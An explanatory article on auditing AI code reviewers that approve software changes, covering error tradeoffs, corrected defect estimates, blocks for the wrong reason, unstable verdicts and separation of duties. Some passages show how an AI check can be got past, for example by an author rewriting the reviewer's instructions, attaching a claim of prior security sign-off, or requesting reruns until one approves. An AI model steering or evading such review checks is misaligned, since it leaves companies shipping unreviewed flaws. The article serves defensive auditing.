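Moving from the lenient to the middle setting prevents 50 false approvals but adds 588 false blocks, or about 12 for each defect stopped. Moving from middle to strict prevents 30 more false approvals but adds 1,666 false blocks, or about 56 per defect. If a false block wastes 20 minutes, the company loses about four hours per defect stopped in the first move and more than 18 in the second. That time would be well spent on stopping a flaw that exposes customer records but not a misaligned button, so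 different kinds of change may need different settings.

OpenAI chose to be lenient with the code reviewer in Codex, its coding tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that they accepted slightly lower recall (another name for sensitivity) in return for findings that developers would trust. They argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy reviewer. They want the reviewer to report findings that maximise:

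P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Some evidence suggests that noise is a problem. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 98 abandoned pull requests that only automated tools had reviewed. In 59 of them, at most 30% of the comments raised a substantial issue. The researchers identified the substantial comments largely by keyword, though, and their study can't show that noise caused anyone to abandon a pull request.

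OpenAI's choice makes sense for a reviewer that advises people. Its formula has no penalty for a defect that the reviewer doesn't report, which is reasonable while a person also reads the code. If the same reviewer became the sole approver, the tradeoff would change, because not reporting a defect would mean approving it.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose a finding takes half an hour to check, the goodwill lost to a false alarm is equivalent to another half hour, and a defect that reaches users does harm equivalent to 20 hours of work. If a human reviewer would catch 80% of the defects the AI didn't report, reporting a real defect saves four hours on average. Under the formula, the AI should then report any suspicion with at least a 22% chance of being right. Without the human reviewer, reporting the defect saves all 20 hours, and the threshold falls to 5%.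 An AI reviewer tuned to work with a human and then used alone would therefore approve some changes despite having suspicions well worth checking.

The company could fix this without filling its pull requests with doubtful comments. The reviewer could still post only its strong findings, while a weaker suspicion would withhold approval and send the change to a person. OpenAI already treats the two uses differently. When it trains models to write code, it uses automatic checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts that they are over-sensitive. Trębacz and colleagues also warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee. Their test of recall used only issues that people had already identified, so it can't show how many unnoticed defects the reviewer misses.

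The instructions and tools around a model can raise or lower its recall. In the SecPRBench study, OpenAI's Codex Security plugin found 8.3 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities than the same model in the ordinary Codex tool, mostly because it reported nothing on some tasks. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more findings to read.

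### How instructions shift the errors

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how changing only the instructions affects wrong approvals and wrong blocks. They gave five models more than 1,400 short programs, half correct and half buggy, from three public collections (HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs). Each model had to decide whether each program met a written requirement, without running the program. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for a reason, and the longest asked for both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no.

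The results for the two larger collections are below. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of buggy programs the model accepted (false approvals) and the second is the percentage of correct programs it rejected (false blocks).

| Model | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 2.4 / 26.2 | 3.7 / 35.9 |
| | With reason | 0.0 / 58.5 | 0.0 / 74.1 |
| | With reason and fix | 0.0 / 73.2 | near 0 / 87.9 |
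| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 8.5 / 25.6 | 10.3 / 34.7 |
| | With reason | 7.3 / 23.2 | 11.1 / 35.1 |
| | With reason and fix | 5.5 / 34.1 | 7.7 / 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 2.4 / 26.2 | 6.6 / 58.5 |
| | With reason | 1.2 / 34.1 | 6.9 / 55.7 |
| | With reason and fix | 0.6 / 36.0 | 5.4 / 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes or no | 17.1 / 57.3 | 3.6 / 74.7 |
| | With reason | 6.7 / 86.6 | 0.4 / 91.9 |
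| | With reason and fix | 6.1 / 84.1 | 1.9 / 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Yes or no | 6.7 / 35.9 | 5.3 / 60.9 |
| | With reason | 14.6 / 31.1 | 7.1 / 47.8 |
| | With reason and fix | 4.9 / 48.8 | 4.3 / 74.3 |

Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts mainly made it more likely to block programs, whether correct or buggy. On MBPP, its false approvals fell from 19 to 0 and its false blocks rose from 184 to about 380. That is about 10 extra false blocks for each false approval avoided, in a collection where half the programs are buggy. If only 2% were buggy, the same shift in error rates would add about 500 false blocks for each false approval avoided.

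The effect varies by model. Asking Mistral for a reason made it more lenient on both collections. On QuixBugs, a smaller set of classic algorithms, Llama accepted 27.5% of buggy programs with the short prompt, 5% when it had to give a reason and 30% when it also had to offer a fix.

These error rates are a poor guide to how a reviewer in use today would perform. The programs are far smaller than most pull requests, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and none of the models could explore a codebase or run a test. In current reviewers too, a harmless-looking edit to the instructions can shift errors between wrong approvals and wrong blocks by an amount nobody can predict from the wording, so the auditor has to measure both rates again after such an edit.

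Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without adding much of the other. When a model rejected a program and offered a fix, Jin and Chen ran the original and the fix on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix did the same or worse. Across the five models, the average rate of false blocks on MBPP fell from 69.0% to 28.9%. The rate of false approvals rose by less than half a percentage point for four models and fell slightly for Gemini. OpenAI found that its reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole repository and run code.

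### Agreement with human reviewers

Comparing the AI reviewer's verdicts with those of human reviewers takes less work than building a test set. North reports that people agreed with Rewind's reviewer about 99% of the time, above the 90% Rewind had required before it let the approvals count. The 99% figure covers only pull requests that the AI reviewer approved and a person also reviewed, so it doesn't measure false blocks.

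High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all changes are sound. If 98% of changes are sound and people judge every change correctly, a program that approves everything will agree with them 98% of the time. The reviewer in the worked example stops three quarters of the defects, but it decides correctly on 9,166 of 10,000 changes, so its agreement is only 91.7%, lower than that of the program that stops no defects.

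Counting only approvals, as Rewind does, ranks the example reviewer above the program that approves everything, but only by a small margin. People would agree with 99.45% of the reviewer's approvals and 98% of the program's, and detecting that difference takes many cases. Rewind was merging about 40 pull requests a day, and its figures cover two weeks. If the AI approved about 40% of them, it made perhaps 160 approvals, and a person also reviewed only some of those. On these assumptions, the program that approves everything would have a 38% chance of two or fewer disagreements in 160, which is at least 99% agreement after rounding.

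People may also agree with an AI reviewer because they have seen its verdict. In its first week, Rewind's reviewer posted verdicts on pull requests but could not approve them, so a person could read the verdict before deciding.

A more useful figure is the share of changes stopped by human reviewers that the AI reviewer also stopped. For a program that approves everything, that share is zero. A statistic called Cohen's kappa makes a similar correction by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

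kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The program that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and the example reviewer has a kappa of 0.24. But kappa takes the human verdict as correct, and human reviewers also miss defects.

Before building its reviewer, Rewind ran a simulated version on about 3,000 past pull requests and looked at where it disagreed with the people who had shipped them. This method finds false blocks with little effort, but it finds few false approvals. People had shipped every one of these pull requests, so a defect that both they and the simulated reviewer missed counts as agreement.

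### Re-reviewing approved changes at random

A test set shows how the reviewer handles known defects. To find out how many unknown defects it lets through, the auditor has to look at changes the reviewer actually approved. A program picks these changes at random, because people would pick the ones that look suspicious, and the results would not apply to the rest. Security specialists or a more thorough AI system then examine the selected changes without seeing the reviewer's original findings.

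The sample has to be fairly large. If 0.55% of approvals are defective, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five or six defective ones. By the rule of three, if an auditor finds none in 300, the true rate could still be 1%. An auditor with limited time can sample login and payment code more heavily, then weight the results to correct for this.

The checker who does the re-review also makes mistakes, and when defects are rare its false alarms can outnumber the real ones. Suppose it flags 6% of the approved changes. On calibration cases, where the auditor knows the answer, it flags 80% of defective changes and leaves 96% of sound ones alone. These are now the checker's sensitivity and specificity, and no longer the AI reviewer's. If the true share of defective approvals is *x*, the flags come from two sources:

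flagged share = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

Solving for *x* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

*x* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the true defect rate is (0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.76, or 2.6%. Among 1,000 approved changes, about 26 are defective and the checker flags 21 of them. It also flags 39 of the 974 sound changes, for a total of 60. The raw rate of 6% is more than double the true rate.

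The correction can be just as large when the checker is a language model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, used a model to judge whether two criticisms made the same point. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction changed the rate of matching criticisms most for pairs of reviewers whose raw rate was about 5% to 8%. At the model's error rates, a raw 5% becomes about 2%.

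A corrected figure can still be very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants had a positive rapid test for HIV. The correction lowers the raw 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people without the infection.

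Estimates for code review are also sensitive to the checker's specificity. In the example, if specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.96, the estimate would halve to 1.3%, and at 0.94 it would be zero. With 1,000 re-reviewed changes, 100 defective calibration cases and 100 sound ones, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, slightly more than the estimate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a rule for dividing up the calibration cases, which in this example gives about seven sound cases for every defective one. With 700 sound cases, the standard error falls to about 1.4 percentage points.

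Having experts examine every flagged change is better still. This removes false alarms from the calculation, so the specificity no longer matters. If the experts confirm 21 of the 60 flagged changes as defective, dividing 21 by the sensitivity of 0.80 gives the same 26 defective changes, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. Most companies could manage to read 60 changes closely.

The formula can give a negative estimate, which is impossible for a true rate. If the checker had flagged only 3% of approvals, for example, the estimate would be −1.3%. Chance can produce a slightly negative estimate when the true rate is close to zero, but a clearly negative estimate means the calibration cases don't resemble the real changes.

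### When escaped defects are harder to spot

The correction assumes that the checker performs as well on approved changes as on the calibration cases. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the proportion of defective cases differs between the two, so a calibration set that is half defective is not a problem in itself. The correction becomes unreliable when the two sets contain different kinds of defects.

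Defects that escape the AI reviewer are usually harder to detect, because the reviewer has already blocked most of the easy ones. Suppose that 120 of the 200 defective changes in the worked example have easy defects and 80 have hard ones. The reviewer blocks 114 of the easy ones and 36 of the hard ones, or 150 in total, so 6 easy defects and 44 hard ones escape. A checker that detects every easy defect and half of the hard ones would have a sensitivity of 80% on the original 200 defects but 56% on the 50 that escaped.

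If the auditor uses a sensitivity of 0.80 when the true value is 0.56, the formula gives 2.6% instead of 3.8%. The error grows as the escaped defects get harder to spot. The correct result is 5.6% at a true sensitivity of 0.40 and 12.5% at 0.20. The error always makes the AI reviewer look safer than it is. Having experts confirm the flags doesn't remove the error, because they never see the defects the checker missed.

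Doctors know this problem as the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common will typically miss a larger share of cases where it is rare, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* gives an example. Researchers often evaluate tuberculosis tests on people who come to a clinic with symptoms, but the tests may detect a far smaller share of cases when health workers screen a whole community.

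Comparisons are even easier to get wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used a language model to grade two other models' answers and corrected both scores with the same calibration cases. On biology questions, the grader was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and a corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The same could happen when a company compares AI-approved with human-approved changes if its checker detects defects more reliably in one group, so each group needs its own calibration cases.

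The best remedy is to calibrate the checker on defects that the AI reviewer has already missed. Changes that the reviewer approved and that later caused incidents are ideal, but there may be only a handful. The test set can supply more. If the reviewer blocks 75% of seeded defects, 400 of them will yield about 100 that it wrongly approved. The auditor adds these to the queue of changes for re-review, without telling the checker, and counts how many it flags. Even the seeded defects that the reviewer missed may be easier to catch than real ones, since someone had to think of them. Reporting a range is therefore more honest than reporting a single corrected figure. For example, the estimate might be 2.6% if the checker catches 80% of escaped defects and 5.6% if it catches 40%.

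## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and verdicts that change on a second run

The error rates calculated so far measure only whether verdicts are correct. An AI reviewer that blocks a defective change counts as right even if the defect it reports isn't the one that makes the change unsafe. The rates also depend on the assumption that the reviewer would reach the same verdict if it read the change again.

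### A block for the wrong reason

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* describes a pull request for a real automation platform, where an AI agent can pause until a person makes a decision. The change let users resume a paused run by sending its identifier to the server, which then loaded the saved run. The server checked that the user had access to the project in the web address, but not that the run belonged to that project. Anyone who obtained the identifier of another project's run could resume it, read the saved conversation and make the pending decision in the owner's place. The researchers confirmed this with a working attack.

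CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer with more than 300,000 installations through GitHub's marketplace, blocked the change, but it reported an unrelated problem with how the user's side of the application displayed a secret. An engineer who fixed the display and resubmitted the change would have left the ownership check missing.

The researchers call this mismatch the verdict–diagnosis gap. The block keeps the unsafe code out, but usually only until the code's author has dealt with the finding. A reviewer that never noticed the real flaw then has no reason to object. A human reviewer might spot the flaw during the delay, but nobody else is checking if the AI reviewer is the only approver.

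The company in the earlier worked example had 200 defective changes, and its reviewer blocked 150 of them. Suppose a third of those blocks gave the wrong reason, and the reviewer approved each of these changes once the author had fixed the reported problem. Another 50 defective changes would be merged, doubling the false approvals from 50 to 100.

### How MalPR-Bench scores a diagnosis

The researchers built a test set, MalPR-Bench, to measure the gap. It has 89 vulnerable pull requests and 50 benign controls from 44 repositories. They wrote a rubric for each vulnerable pull request and froze it before grading began. The rubric gives the expected verdict, the target flaw, the facts about the code that a correct diagnosis must establish, and acceptable alternative descriptions. It also lists neighbouring problems that earn no credit. If the researchers revise a rubric, they regrade every review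 that depends on it.

Each review of a vulnerable change gets three yes-or-no scores:

- Verdict (*V*): the reviewer blocked the change.
- Identification (*I*): the review describes the affected behaviour, the missing or broken security condition, and the consequence. "Authorization issue" is too vague to count.
- Evidence (*E*): the review also supports that description with the right facts and places in the code.

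A block is attributable, meaning the right flaw justifies it, only if all three scores are yes. Two language models graded identification and evidence without knowing which system had written the review. Two people then settled the models' disagreements and spot-checked cases where the models agreed. The two people decided together, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed independently.

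Yang and colleagues used a similarly strict standard in SecPRBench. In one case, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, altered how a function numbered its tables, but a caller still used the old numbering and could reach the wrong table. A reviewer gets credit for explaining this mismatch, but not for a general warning about array bounds on the same line. Grading by location alone would have credited about three quarters of the reviews of changes in which the target flaw had already been fixed.

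### CodeRabbit and PRGuard on 31 changes

MalPR-Bench also introduces PRGuard, an AI reviewer meant to narrow the gap. An ordinary program first collects code related to the change, such as the functions that call it and similar functions elsewhere. A model then describes the change and proposes flaws, and a separate model call tests each proposed flaw against the code. A fixed rule blocks the change if any flaw is confirmed. If a flaw is plausible but part of the proof is missing, PRGuard only comments.

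The study compared CodeRabbit with PRGuard running on DeepSeek v4-pro, an open-weight model. Of the 31 vulnerable changes that both tools reviewed, 12 contained flaws that the researchers had originally discovered with PRGuard. Subtracting the results for those 12 from the totals gives the rows for the other 19.

| Cases | Reviewer | Blocked | Identified the flaw | Supplied the evidence | Attributable blocks |
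|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | CodeRabbit | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| | PRGuard | 22 | 22 | 20 | 19 |
| 12 discovered with PRGuard | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | PRGuard | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other 19 | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| | PRGuard | 12 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

A third of CodeRabbit's blocks (8 of 24) were not for the target flaw. This happened mostly when the code lacked a check it needed. Of 14 such changes, both reviewers blocked nine, but CodeRabbit identified the flaw in three and PRGuard in nine. A diff shows a deleted check but not one that was never written, so the reviewer has to work out that the check should exist, often by finding a similar function that has one.

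CodeRabbit also did worse when the evidence for a flaw lay outside the files the change touched. It identified 16 of the 24 flaws with evidence in those files and none of the seven with evidence elsewhere. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

The table is much weaker evidence that PRGuard is the better product. PRGuard's makers ran the comparison, and PRGuard had already caught 12 of the cases when running on another model, GPT-5.5. On the other 19, the two reviewers identified the same number of flaws, and CodeRabbit had more attributable blocks. The gap was also smaller there, at two of CodeRabbit's 14 blocks, compared with six of its ten on the cases PRGuard had already caught. Nobody chose any of the cases by looking at CodeRabbit's output, so its wrong diagnoses are real failures. But a company can't use 31 difficult cases to estimate how often its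 own reviewer will block for the wrong reason.

PRGuard blocked four of the 50 controls with DeepSeek and five with GPT-5.5, which suggests that it doesn't simply block everything. CodeRabbit blocked none of the six controls it reviewed, but with so few, its true rate of false blocks could still be almost 40%.

The study also ran CodeQL, GitHub's rule-based code scanner, with its standard extended set of security rules. The rules applied to 21 of the 31 changes. CodeQL identified none of the target flaws and raised one blocking alarm about something else. The study didn't test custom rules, which a company could write for the checks its code requires.

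### Finding the right code, and acting on it

A reviewer that sees only the diff is unlikely to notice a missing check. On 12 changes with missing checks, PRGuard blocked at most one when it had only the diff, and five or six, depending on the model, when it ran in full. But access to the whole repository isn't enough either. The researchers let OpenAI's Codex agent search the code freely and ran it twice on each of seven vulnerable changes. It identified three of the four flaws whose evidence was in a file the change touched. Finding the other three required comparing the change with similar code elsewhere. Codex blocked those changes in four of six runs but never identified the flaw.

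A reviewer can also identify a flaw and still not block the change. In 37 of the test changes, the researchers had removed an existing security check, so the removal was visible in the diff. PRGuard with GPT-5.5 described the flaw in all 37 but blocked only 26. A person reading the other 11 reviews would probably have acted on the description, but a program that reads only the verdict would not. An auditor should therefore read the comments on approved changes as well as the reasons for blocks.

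### Wrong reasons in other tests

Models were giving correct answers for the wrong reasons before AI reviewers began approving software changes. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023) reported this problem, and *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) traced some of these cases to code that the model couldn't see.

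Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, asked ten models whether pieces of real code were vulnerable and why. The models gave wrong reasoning for 725 of their 2,394 correct verdicts, or 30.3%. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the line with the bug as good practice. A developer who trusted the report would have fixed the wrong line. The ten models are old by now. The language model that graded the explanations was also wrong in about 9% of its rejections, so the true share may be slightly lower.

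Newer models still misdiagnose flaws. SecPRBench tested eight of them, including GPT-6 sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Yang and colleagues found that in 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but described the wrong problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a widely used data transfer tool, left the program with a reference to memory that it would later free. All eight agents reported a problem in the flawed file, but four said the memory would never be freed, which is nearly the opposite of the real fault.

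### Verdicts that change between runs

Language models can give different answers to the same input, and setting their randomness to zero doesn't always prevent it. *VeeReview* (2026) had one model score 19 pull requests three times each. Only five received the same overall score all three times.

The PRGuard researchers ran their reviewer twice on 44 vulnerable changes. The verdict switched between blocking and not blocking on eight of them (18%) with GPT-5.5 and on 11 (25%) with DeepSeek. DeepSeek failed to block only seven of the 44 in its first run, so at least four of the 11 were changes it blocked the first time and let through the second.

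The diagnoses changed less often than the verdicts. With DeepSeek, the identification score changed on only three of the 44, so in most of the 11 cases where the verdict changed, the reviewer probably described the same flaw twice but made a different decision about it. A company could reduce this instability by sending a change to a person whenever the review describes a serious flaw, whatever the verdict.

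Repeated scans can produce similar totals even when they flag different code. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical AI scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings, but together they flagged 243 different places in the code, and only 56 of those appeared in all ten.

False findings may vary more between runs than true ones. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, scanned ten small JavaScript projects five times with each of five Claude configurations. When a configuration found a flaw on the reference list, it usually found it in all five runs (134 of 158 such findings). Of the 161 findings not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run. The company Snyk ran the study and produced the list with its own scanner, so an unlisted finding isn't necessarily false. In one project, all 25 model runs reported a database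 flaw that the scanner had probably missed.

Consistent results can still be wrong. In another project, all 25 runs reported a similar database flaw in a function that only printed the query and never contacted a database. In the largest project, one configuration got the same score all five times while missing every listed case of a flaw that lets users reach files outside a permitted folder.

### Blocking if either run blocks

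A company worried about unstable verdicts could run every review twice and block a change if either run blocks it. The reviewer in the worked example blocks 75% of defective changes and 8% of sound ones. If the two runs are independent, a sound change passes both with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846, so the rate of false blocks rises to 15.4%. A defective change passes both with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the two runs together block 93.75% of defective changes.

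But two runs of the same model on the same change are rarely independent. If the reviewer can't recognise a particular flaw, it will miss that flaw however often it runs. The false blocks may still accumulate, so the company could pay the full price and catch nothing more. The table shows this extreme, along with an invented case in between, for 10,000 changes of which 200 are defective:

| Rule | Defects caught | Sound changes blocked | False approvals | False blocks |
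|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 75% | 8% | 50 | 784 |
| Either of two, all errors independent | 93.75% | 15.4% | about 13 | 1,505 |
| Either of two, same defects missed each time | 75% | 15.4% | 50 | 1,505 |
| Either of two, in-between case | 82% | 11% | 36 | 1,078 |

Tal and colleagues found that the matches stayed stable while the extras shifted, which is closer to the third row. The PRGuard reruns are more encouraging because verdicts on truly vulnerable changes varied, but the researchers didn't report how verdicts on the controls varied.

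An auditor can find out which row applies by running each test case twice. Suppose both runs block 68 of 100 defective changes, exactly one blocks another 14, and neither blocks the remaining 18. A case on which the runs disagree counts half towards the average single-run rate and fully under the "either" rule, which gives:

Rate under "either" = average single-run rate + half the disagreement rate

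Blocking a change when either run blocks it adds half the disagreement rate to the single-run block rate, so the reviewer would catch 75% + 7% = 82% of defects. This calculation doesn't assume that the runs are independent. If the runs disagree on 6% of sound changes, false blocks rise from 8% to 11%. Blocking only when both runs block subtracts half the disagreement rate instead, so the reviewer would catch 68% of defects and block 5% of sound changes.

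Taking the majority of three runs can catch fewer flaws than a single run. If the reviewer catches a certain flaw only 30% of the time, a majority of three will catch it about 22% of the time. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out what two runs per case can reveal about the accuracy of a majority vote. If a single run is right more than half the time, a majority of three is certain to improve on it only when the two runs disagree more than twice as often as they are both wrong. For example, if two runs disagree on 14% of defective changes and are both wrong on 18%, improvement isn't certain. Liu's formulas then put the share of defects caught by a majority of three between 72% and 81%, compared with 75% for one run. The formulas assume that runs don't influence one another and that each case has its own fixed chance of success.

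Stronger models may benefit less from voting. On general benchmarks, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models that reasoned before answering made fewer errors, but repeated the same wrong answer more often when they were wrong.

Repeated runs can also let defective changes through if an author can request new reviews and needs only one approval. A defective change that the reviewer blocks 75% of the time would then have a 58% chance of at least one approval in three independent runs. Each block should stand until someone confirms that the author has fixed the reported problem. This rule protects only against flaws that the review identified.

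### A scoring sheet for verdicts

The sheet below combines MalPR-Bench's scores with a repeat run and the four groups of reasoning errors that Lu and colleagues describe. An auditor fills in one sheet for each defective change. The right-hand column scores CodeRabbit's review of the resumed-run case.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target flaw | The behaviour, the missing condition and the consequence, written before reading the review | Any user with the identifier can resume another project's run because the server doesn't check ownership |
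| Type of flaw | Unsafe code present, or required check missing | Check missing |
| Where the evidence is | Changed lines, same file, or another file | Another file |
| Verdict, first run | Block, approve or send to a human | Block |
| Verdict, second run | The same, from a new pull request | No second run |
| Flaw identified | Yes only if the review describes the target flaw | No |
| Evidence supplied | Yes only if the review identifies the flaw and cites the code that proves it | No |
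| Result of the suggested repair | Flaw removed or flaw remains | Flaw remains |
| Attributable block | Yes only if the reviewer blocked, identified the flaw and supplied the evidence | No |
| Error in reasoning | Wrong place, misread code, faulty logic, or invented or exaggerated facts | Wrong place |

To test the suggested repair, an engineer makes only the changes the review asks for and then retries the attack. The result gives a clear answer when two graders disagree about whether a vague finding describes the flaw.

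In a sample of real verdicts, nobody has recorded in advance which flaw the AI should find, so a security specialist has to read each change and record any flaws before opening the AI's review. For sound changes, it is enough to record the two verdicts and any false findings.

The auditor then adds up each score separately. Suppose the reviewer blocks 45 of 60 defective changes, but only 29 of the blocks are attributable. Its detection rate is 75% counting all blocks and 48% counting only attributable ones, though with 60 cases the second figure could be from about 36% to 61%. If a person investigates every block, the first rate may be a fair measure of the protection the company gets. If authors fix what the AI reports and the AI then approves the result, the second rate is safer to plan with.

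## When a second reviewer is independent of the first

A model run twice repeats many of its mistakes, so a company may add a different reviewer, as Rewind does with a model from a second vendor. How much this helps depends on how independent the second reviewer is in its authority, information and errors. It has independent authority if the author of a change can't control whether the reviewer approves it. It has independent information if it reaches its verdict without seeing the first verdict or the author's case for the change. Its errors are independent if it is no more likely than usual to miss a defect that the first reviewer missed.

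Two models that review a change without access to each other's verdicts can still miss the same flaw, and a colleague with the authority to refuse a change may still follow the AI's approval. An auditor therefore checks separately whether the second reviewer can refuse a change, what information it has about the first review, and whether the two reviewers tend to make the same errors.

### Who may approve whose change

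Separation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a change must not be the only one to approve it. It protects a company against dishonest employees and stolen accounts as well as honest mistakes.

SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, has an especially explicit version of this rule. Only level 4, the highest level of SLSA's *Source* requirements, demands code review. At that level, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers, but an AI approval can't replace either of them. If an AI agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to review it.

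SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, such as a bot that moves code between repositories or Dependabot, which updates outside packages. SLSA requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code. The author of a change can rewrite Copilot's review instructions, so whether an AI reviewer like Copilot qualifies may depend on whether those instructions count as its code. The purpose of level 4 is clearer. It is meant to stop one person from changing the software alone, and a reviewer that the author can steer doesn't prevent that.

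A company that relies on AI approval could still aim for level 3, where it defines its own technical controls, documents what they mean and enforces them continuously. If it merges changes while the AI reviewer is switched off, its record of continuous enforcement must restart.

Two other widely used standards are less specific about who approves changes. SOC 2 is a standard for auditing companies that handle other businesses' data. Its criterion CC8.1 calls for a company to authorise, test and approve changes, but doesn't require a person to give the approval. NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls. Control CM-3 calls for an organisation to review proposed changes and approve or reject them with security in mind, which also allows software to do this. Control AC-5 covers the separation of duties between individuals, and the organisation decides which duties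 to separate. An outside assessor may still expect a person to approve changes, and the company's own description of its controls may be stricter than the standard. If that description states that a second engineer approves every change, an AI approval doesn't comply with it.

On GitHub, Copilot's approvals are off by default, and an enterprise or organisation can keep them off in all its repositories. GitHub withdraws a Copilot approval if the author pushes new commits afterwards, as it does with a human's approval. This fits SLSA's requirement that a review cover the final version. GitHub says the person who requests a Copilot review can choose a lighter or more thorough one, so an auditor should check whether authors can choose the lighter review for their own changes.

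When Copilot writes a change on GitHub, the person who asked for it can approve it, but that approval doesn't count, and someone else must approve. This rule doesn't settle whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. An auditor should test this in a spare repository that requires one approval. If the change merges with only Copilot's approval, one developer can get code into the product without another person seeing it.

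### What the second reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees an earlier verdict may defer to it or look only where the first reviewer looked. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested several review arrangements on ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted five errors in each item, 150 in total. Claude and three models from OpenAI and Google then looked for the errors in 900 review sessions.

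Claude reviewed an item, then was asked in the same conversation to review it again and concentrate on what it hadn't mentioned before. The second review found 22.7% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% for a single review in a fresh session, and a smaller share of its findings matched planted errors. This was the only arrangement that scored significantly worse than the fresh session. A fresh session by itself gave little benefit, though, since Claude did about as well when it reviewed the material once in the conversation where it had written it.

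Song also tested whether reviewers do better without the original request. Without it, the three outside models' F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, changed by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 percentage points. Song didn't test these differences for significance, so they are a weak reason to hide the request from a reviewer. A reviewer needs the request to notice when a change doesn't fulfill it, but doesn't need the author's claim that the change is safe.

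An auditor can measure how much such claims influence the verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a method for AI judges that compare two pieces of code. The researchers leave the code unchanged but tell the judge that most people prefer one version, or attach a long justification of one version. For a code reviewer, the auditor could submit the same defective change twice, once with a plain description and once with a note saying that the security team has already checked it. If the note produces more approvals over many pairs, the reviewer is relying on the author's word. With Copilot, the description can also influence which outside information the reviewer looks up.

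In a system with several agents, the auditor should check which agents read the others' findings. Cloudflare's coordinator, for example, starts from the specialists' findings, so it provides little independent check on flaws they all missed. The auditor can also more easily count a person's review as a second opinion if that person records a verdict before reading the AI's.

### How often both reviewers miss a defect

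Suppose each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If their errors are correlated, the probability that both miss it is *p*² plus the covariance of their errors.

The covariance of two events is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. Here that is P(both miss) − *p*². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each reviewer's standard deviation is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], so the product is *p*(1 − *p*) and the covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

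P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Two reviewers that each miss 20% of defects miss 4% together if their errors are independent. At ρ = 0.5, they miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. The table also shows two better reviewers:

| ρ | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

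Wrongly assuming that two reviewers are independent underestimates their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the reviewers are good. If the correlation between their misses is ρ = 0.5, the joint miss rate is three times what it would be under independence for reviewers that each miss 20%, but more than ten times for reviewers that each miss 5%.

If the reviewers have different miss rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

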